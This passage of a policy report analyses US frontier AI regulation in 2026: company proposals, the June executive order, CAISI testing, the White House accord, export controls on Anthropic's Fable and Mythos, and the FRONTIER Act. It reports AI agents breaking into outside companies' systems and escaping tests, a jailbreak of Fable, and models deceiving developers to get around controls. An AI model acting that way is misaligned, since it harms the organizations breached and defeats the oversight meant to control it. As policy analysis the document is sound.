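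Later that month, OpenAI promised to let outside organizations evaluate its models during training, internal use and release. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, these evaluations could last weeks or months, and OpenAI wanted both sides to agree on the scope of each request. Anthropic had already offered its evaluators more freedom, including over what they published.

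### An international body modeled on the nuclear agency

Altman's international proposal draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Well before 2026, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an AI equivalent that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman returned to the idea at a summit in India in February 2026, saying the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to change, as Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026) reports.

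In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that such an organization should enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. Nine days later, Altman suggested an international forum to heads of government at a G7 lunch, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

Sam Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his description of a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

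The incentive to comply is therefore access to the technology. This could work well on a country that has no frontier developer and wants American models. It would have less effect on a company that already has a frontier model, unless member governments also closed their markets to it.

Checking compliance would also be harder than in the nuclear case. Inspectors could visit a data center as they would an enrichment plant, but they could not see what a model is learning. OpenAI's older post proposed tracking computing power and energy use, which might reveal a large hidden training run but not whether the developer had tested the resulting model properly. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society help set the standards.

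OpenAI's next proposal, on 21 September, was more modest. It called for common technical standards for measuring capabilities, supervising automated research and reporting incidents, and each government would decide whether to write them into law. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI specified that the standards were not meant to create a system of licensing, mandatory review before release or model approval. This doesn't contradict the June plan, which left mandatory testing to national law. Neither document would give an official the power to stop a release, which the authority in the older post would have had.

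### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

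To help set the thresholds, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which it called its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

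A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better.

A perplexity threshold would address one weakness of the compute thresholds in state law. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and perplexity measures part of that capability rather than the compute used. Regulators could also track it during training. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and allows for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to detect such gains.

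OpenAI argued for shared standards so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. It had some experience of this problem because it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. The same argument favors a binding rule, because a rival that ignores a voluntary standard gains from everyone else's restraint. But the November post doesn't specify a law or an enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

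### Google DeepMind's standards body

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

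The AI version would also get most of its money from industry, since it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis asked for its board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The organization would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

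The body would decide which models to cover using their scores on a set of benchmarks that it updated regularly. A model that matched the leaders would therefore count as a frontier model even if its developer had used much less than 10^26 FLOPs to train it. But someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold, although Hassabis expected companies to want the prestige of the title "Frontier Lab".

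His plan would become stricter in stages. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. They would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually develop its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the US market. This requirement could extend to foreign and open-weight models. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

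Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests worked, or what law would then make them mandatory. FINRA's authority comes from a federal law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. A private AI body would need similar legal backing to keep a model off the market, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the tests could become mandatory.

If it got that far, it could be stricter than the main option in Anthropic's June framework, because a developer would have to pass the test before releasing a model even if no agency had objected.

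Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 and called the administration's response "very positive" in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

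### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Much of the industry praised Hassabis's proposal, which makes support for it easy to overestimate. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "important". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also praised it. In September, he publicly backed Amodei's call for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies, InfoCom reports.

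None of these remarks commits Microsoft or xAI to supporting a particular law. A company could welcome Hassabis's plan for its voluntary first stage and still oppose a bill that made the tests compulsory. Both companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the voluntary stage would add little to their existing commitments.

Meta's position was even less clear. In mid-July, Axios reported in *AI godfathers converge on regulations* that it had heard Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing a memo of his own. This suggests that Meta wanted a say in the debate, but doesn't show whether it would support binding rules.

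### Where the three leading companies agree and differ

Axios reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed regulation in writing within five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, the United States to take the lead, and the rules to cover only the most capable models. They had not agreed on who should do the testing or what should happen after a bad result.

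| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Google DeepMind, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 FLOPs, if the developer also meets a revenue or spending test | The "most capable", with no threshold given | Those that reach set benchmark scores |
| Who tests | Independent evaluators | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
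| Who decides on release | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | The developer | The developer at first; later, the model must pass the body's test |
| When testing becomes mandatory | Within six months of enactment | When CAISI has the capacity | When the tests have proved effective |
| State law | Overridden on a few subjects, if federal law is strong enough | Overridden on frontier safety | Not addressed |

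Axios summed up the dispute as a choice between three existing regulators: an aviation agency for Amodei, FINRA for Hassabis and the IAEA for Altman. This compares proposals of different kinds. Altman's forum was international, while OpenAI's plan for American law was the CAISI evaluation, in which the government advises but the company makes the decision. Axios also described all three men as wanting bodies that could limit access to dangerous systems, which fits Altman's forum but not OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

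The developers also agree less than they seem to about having one national system. OpenAI wanted a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety, while Anthropic set conditions for this that few bills would meet. Hassabis's essay does not mention the states. A bill that overrode state law in return for modest federal duties could therefore divide companies that all say they want federal regulation.

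All three plans could also favor the companies that proposed them. Axios reported that critics feared the rules would entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already employ the lawyers and security staff that a complicated testing process requires. The companies would address this by exempting developers below the frontier. Khan points out that this protects a start-up only until it builds a model good enough to compete. It then has to pay for the same audits and evaluations as its much richer rivals.

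## What does the executive branch ask of developers, and what has moved it?

The Trump administration already runs a version of the pre-release testing that the leading developers wanted, but participation is voluntary and the government keeps the testing standards secret. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, ten days after the president signed an order ruling out mandatory licensing.

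### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

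The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify however little compute its developer used. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

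The order's 30 days count back from the date a developer gives its model to selected partners, although Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* describes them as a period before public release. Developers sometimes give a powerful model to selected organizations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If a developer planned to give its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could see it from the beginning of September, two months before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before the partners got it would still be within the order's terms.

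The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines, and it specifies that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also does not let officials hold back a model that does badly in the tests. Much of the rest of the order concerns defense against hackers, including a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate repairs to software flaws. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

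The administration had considered going further, and Business Standard reports that officials discussed mandatory government approval of new models. Trump was due to sign the order in late May but called off the ceremony, saying he disliked parts of the text and feared it would weaken the United States against China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had reportedly objected to him in person. Tech Policy Press compared the May draft with the final order and found that both ruled out mandatory licensing, but that the final order cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

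### CAISI's agreements and a secret framework

CAISI's testing began before the order and is separate from it. In May 2026 the office signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's policies. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests.

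These agreements cover national security risks in general, whereas the June order singles out cyber capability. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through CAISI's parent agency. The NSA decides which models are covered. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with CAISI and still not know whether the NSA considered its model covered.

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August, and they had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Days before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed the open questions, including what the review would involve and whether it was really voluntary. Publishing the framework would have settled some of them, but the agencies did not publish it. CBS News' *White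 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or even disclose who took part. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is publicly known only because Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive".

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. The government has a good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But publishing the procedure, including who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what the government does after a bad result, would not help anyone cheat.

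Financial regulators have made demands of the likely victims of AI-driven attacks instead of the developers. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves. It adds that US bank regulators had also begun acting months before the White House reached its September accord with the developers.

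### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The six executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

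Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
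2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

This covers more kinds of risk than the June order, adding biology, chemistry and a model's own misbehavior to hacking by people. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that governments might eventually write the measures into law.

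The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits, PYMNTS notes. It doesn't name an auditor either. A company could hire a firm of its choice, receive a damning report, show it to the board committee and promise fixes without telling the public or the government. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted version of each audit.

Even an excellent auditor could miss a lot. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have little leverage with the companies and face possible conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control worked in testing, and one could still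 fail in use soon afterward.

President Biden obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in July 2023, as Sanger (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Sanger thinks the 2026 accord goes further in one respect, because companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development process. That reading is generous, because an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the third layer. Anthropic had promised to host evaluators permanently, but it did so on its own, earlier in the month of the accord.

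The accord had no timetable for two months, until officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance. None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would keep their new promises.

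### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a broken promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It may also have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission has long used the law against companies that published a privacy policy and then ignored it. To do so, the commission has to show that a company misled reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. An AI developer that advertised independent audits to hospitals and banks, but had never hired an auditor, would fit that description well.

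Most of the accord would be harder to enforce. The commitment that companies "should" have robust controls is so vague that almost any company could claim to have kept it. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much more definite, and anyone can check it if the company has to say whether it hired one. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. The commission also couldn't act against a company that openly withdrew from the accord before changing its practices, because customers would know that the company no longer promised to follow it.

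The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is already investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects him to demand documents and testimony from executives. He is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the head of national intelligence, leads the group, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). It is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

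### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, instead of waiting for voluntary cooperation, the administration sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States. Fable, which Anthropic had released that week, is the same underlying model as Mythos, but with safeguards that make it refuse many requests about hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

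Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government had not published its evidence. The company also reported that it had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before launch. If that is right, voluntary testing did not protect it from an order days later.

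The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule, meant mainly to keep American goods from foreign military-intelligence services, that lets the department require a licence for specific exports. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

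It is uncertain whether the law reaches this far. When someone in Paris sends a question to Fable, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent back. According to Harvard Law Review, the unsettled question is whether the developer has then exported anything. Tech Policy Press found that the rules give Commerce considerable flexibility but fit AI systems badly. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which did not resolve the question.

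Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model. It restricts access by foreigners, and Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' citizenship could have kept selling to Americans, including any who wanted to use the model for hacking. Such an order also would not stop a developer's American staff from training or using a dangerous model inside the company.

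The controls lasted 18 days. Late in June the government let a small group of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also committed to giving government partners early access to models with new capabilities in sensitive areas and to quickly sharing any jailbreaks it discovered.

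The June order had asked developers to offer early access voluntarily. Anthropic promised it while two of its most valuable products were off the market. The company remained formally free to refuse, but after June any developer had reason to think that refusing could cost it money.

The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. The 12 June letter covered only Anthropic's two models, and the executive order gave officials no power to delay a model, so the delay needed either a separate legal order or OpenAI's consent. If OpenAI consented, what had happened to Anthropic probably made it easier for officials to ask.

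The timing of the Fable order fits a hurried reaction to the jailbreak at least as well as a reprisal against Anthropic, though some people saw the order as part of a feud. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. After the shutdown, the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's planned stock market listing, as LBC reports in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. But Commerce issued the order, not the Pentagon, and the NSA had kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute.

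In its statement, Anthropic repeated Amodei's call for a legal power to block models, but objected that the government had acted through a secret letter with no technical findings. The episode also shows that the executive branch had found a power to block a model, with no published test for using it and no clear limits.

### Which events moved the administration

| 2026 | Event | Federal action |
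|---|---|---|
| April to May | Mythos shows an exceptional ability to find software flaws; some in the industry object to a draft order | White House chief of staff meets Amodei; CAISI signs three agreements; Trump postpones the order |
| 2 June | Anthropic offers Mythos to 150 more organizations | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | Officials learn of a jailbreak of Fable | Commerce imposes export controls |
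| July | AI agents break into outside companies; more than 1,000 AI workers ask for tools to slow development | |
| By 3 August | | Agencies finish the secret testing framework |
| September | Amodei calls for slower development; an Anthropic researcher resigns in protest | Accord signed |
| October | | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force |
| 30 November to 3 December | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits on capabilities | Officials set dates for the accord |

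Mythos is the best-supported explanation for the change in policy. Business Standard reports that it led the White House to speed up work already in progress under the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who met Amodei on 17 April. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) also cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a cause. The order's text fits this explanation, since it defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities and directs agencies to get AI tools to hospitals, banks and utilities for their defense. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution by an administration that had begun by dismantling Biden's rules.

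CAISI's May agreements have a weaker link to Mythos, though the model may have sped up their signing. News Ghana notes the alarm over Mythos that spring, but also reports that the agreements fulfilled a promise the administration had made the previous July.

On 2 June, before any of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump gave agencies 60 days to produce the testing framework, and they finished more or less on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework came weeks after the July break-ins. The break-ins don't explain why it appeared in August, though they may have changed what was in it.

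That summer's breaches almost certainly influenced the accord. One of its clauses covers the same problem, models entering systems in unintended ways, and three signatories had disclosed such incidents. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Baker Botts also links the breaches to the tougher line from federal agencies, including Ferguson's investigation.

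The administration's two responses were badly out of proportion, however. A disputed jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, had harmed nobody led to a worldwide shutdown within days of the model's release, while actual break-ins led to an agreement without penalties more than two months later. The difference may be partly legal. Export controls let officials restrict a product that foreigners can use, but the July agents were still inside a company's testing program, so there was no release to stop. The administration's poor relations with Anthropic may also have played a part, but no public evidence establishes how much.

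Calls to slow AI development had the least visible effect. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, CBS News reports. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI developers believed their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The accord that followed does not limit the pace of AI development. These appeals may have helped persuade Trump to invite the executives to Washington, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the break-ins, because Amodei used the Hugging Face attack as one of his main arguments.

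The reason for the December timetable is also uncertain. Officials announced it three days after Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on AI capabilities, and a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Either event could have hurried them. But the accord had no dates and would have needed some eventually, and the timetable adds no limits on capabilities and no penalties.

### Why the administration stops at voluntary measures

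Competition with China is the reason officials give most often. Trump cited it when he postponed the June order, and he has said that "China could not be happier" about opposition to new data centers in the United States. The argument is that the American lead shrinks if American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers don't.

How much a review shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. If American companies are six months ahead, a 90-day review that halted all their work would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day review would use up a sixth. But a company can train its next model while officials test the last one, so a review before release mostly delays sales. It delays research only to the extent that researchers elsewhere need the new model. The argument about losing the lead is much stronger against Amodei's proposed limits on training and on AI-run research,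 because those would slow development itself.

The administration's own actions also weaken the argument. Its export order took Fable away from customers worldwide without notice, and they could turn to a competitor in the meantime. A scheduled review with published rules would probably have cost American companies less. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were necessary, which is some sign that their governments could agree on precautions. An agreement that each side could verify would answer the fear of falling behind, but verification would be very difficult.

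The second reason is that regulation could hold back innovation. The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as another step in a deregulatory program that includes the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Ferguson went further and warned that companies might cite safety to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

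He has a point, and critics of the developers' own plans make it too. But whether a rule protects established companies from competition depends on whom it covers. Penalties that applied only to the six companies that signed the accord, for breaking promises they have already made, would not burden start-ups.

Trump's third reason is that he trusts the companies. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters on the day of the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. When someone asked why the rules weren't tougher, he replied that the executives "love" America, as Free Press Journal reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The vice president made a more practical case for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive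 order and industry accord*. That case has some merit, because the companies understand their models better than any official does. CAISI's tests also depend on the companies' willingness to hand over versions without safeguards, and a developer that feared a ban might share less.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write Biden's voluntary 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the people behind them had known they would not be enough. Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, which wants more regulation, but Sanger makes the same case by pointing out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft.

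Self-policing also requires a company to notice what its models are doing. Sanger writes that companies discovered nearly all of the summer's incidents afterwards, and PYMNTS reports that some of the organizations under attack never noticed. If neither the developer nor the victim detects a break-in, the developer can't act to prevent another, however good its intentions. The administration didn't trust Anthropic's judgment in June, when the company insisted that Fable's safeguards were good enough.

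Trump and Ferguson reply that existing law can deal with anyone who misbehaves, but that is doubtful for the July break-ins. The main federal computer crime law, which the June order directs prosecutors to enforce, generally punishes people who break into a system intentionally. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a developer intended the attack if its agents escaped from a test because of careless security. Civil suits like California's can address carelessness, but only after someone has been harmed.

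## What would the bills before Congress require?

Most of the frontier AI bills in Congress would put duties on developers before anyone is harmed, which current federal law rarely does. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the secretary of commerce shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But neither chamber had voted on it by early December 2026, and Trahan was rewriting it without the agreement of her Republican co-author, Obernolte.

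### The Great American AI Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft's four parts covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The frontier part followed the state laws closely. Any developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOPs and had more than $50 million in revenue would have had to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

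The bipartisan draft would have imposed heavier duties on AI developers starting at $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have had to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and hire a licensed independent evaluator to examine them every six months. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

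The draft's $50 million minimum was new. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws apply their basic duties to frontier developers of any size. Under the draft, a laboratory funded only by investors could have trained a frontier model without having any duties to the government. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth about $32 billion but had nothing on sale.

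The draft would have given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident could count even if it hurt nobody, which made the draft broader than the state laws on that point. But the draft didn't count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as an incident. It also didn't require the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, so ten attacks that killed six people each could have counted together.

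Each day of a violation would have counted separately, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could have owed $30 million. The state maximum is $1 million for a first violation, but whether the draft was stricter would depend on how a court counted violations. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may have been more lenient, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

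FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in an appropriations law. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Its ban on state laws about model development would have lasted three years, a limit that did not apply to the federal duties.

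The software industry's main trade groups supported the draft, but the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. The White House was another obstacle, since it had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

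### Splitting the draft between committees

The House refers a bill to every committee with authority over part of its subject, and any of them can hold it up. The draft covered teacher training and research grants as well as frontier safety, so it could have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan divided most of it into 11 smaller bills. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

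The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and also to the Science Committee for the parts within its authority. In September it was still waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November. He planned to recombine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November he still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January.

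Dividing the draft let the less contested parts advance, but it also separated the safety rules from their funding. The FRONTIER Act appropriates nothing and doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Congress could therefore fund CAISI without regulating developers, or pass the rules without funding the office that would carry them out. The Canary Institute suspects that the sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research were in the draft partly to win votes. A combined bill in December would reunite those sections with the safety rules, but Congress would have to agree on much more in much less time.

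### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long, about a quarter of the draft's length. Three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) sponsored it. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

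| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | Above 10^26 FLOPs and $50 million in revenue | Above 10^26 FLOPs, whatever the revenue |
| Safety framework | Above $500 million in revenue | Above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside scrutiny | Licensed evaluator every six months for all large developers | Annual compliance audit; licensed evaluator only for the very largest |
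| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Deception by a model | Not an incident | An incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Blocking authority | None | Secretary of commerce, in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| State law | Bars rules on model development for three years | Bars rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

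The new thresholds only partly close the loophole for laboratories without revenue. Such a laboratory would have to report incidents and publish information about each model it released. However much it spent, it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, because the higher tiers apply only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. The spending test also excludes from those tiers some companies that the June draft treated as large developers. A company earning $600 million a year and spending $300 million a year on AI would have been a large developer under that draft. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the basic duties, because its three-year spending of $900 million is below the threshold.

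The very largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Canary Institute estimates that about five qualify. The under secretary could raise any of these thresholds, including the computing-power threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, but couldn't lower them. Only Congress could extend the rules to a dangerous model below that computing-power threshold.

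The FRONTIER Act clearly goes further than the states on safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois let each company decide how demanding its framework is, while the bill would have the under secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Large developers would also have to register with the government, as they must in New York, and could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The fine would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

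### How the evaluations would work

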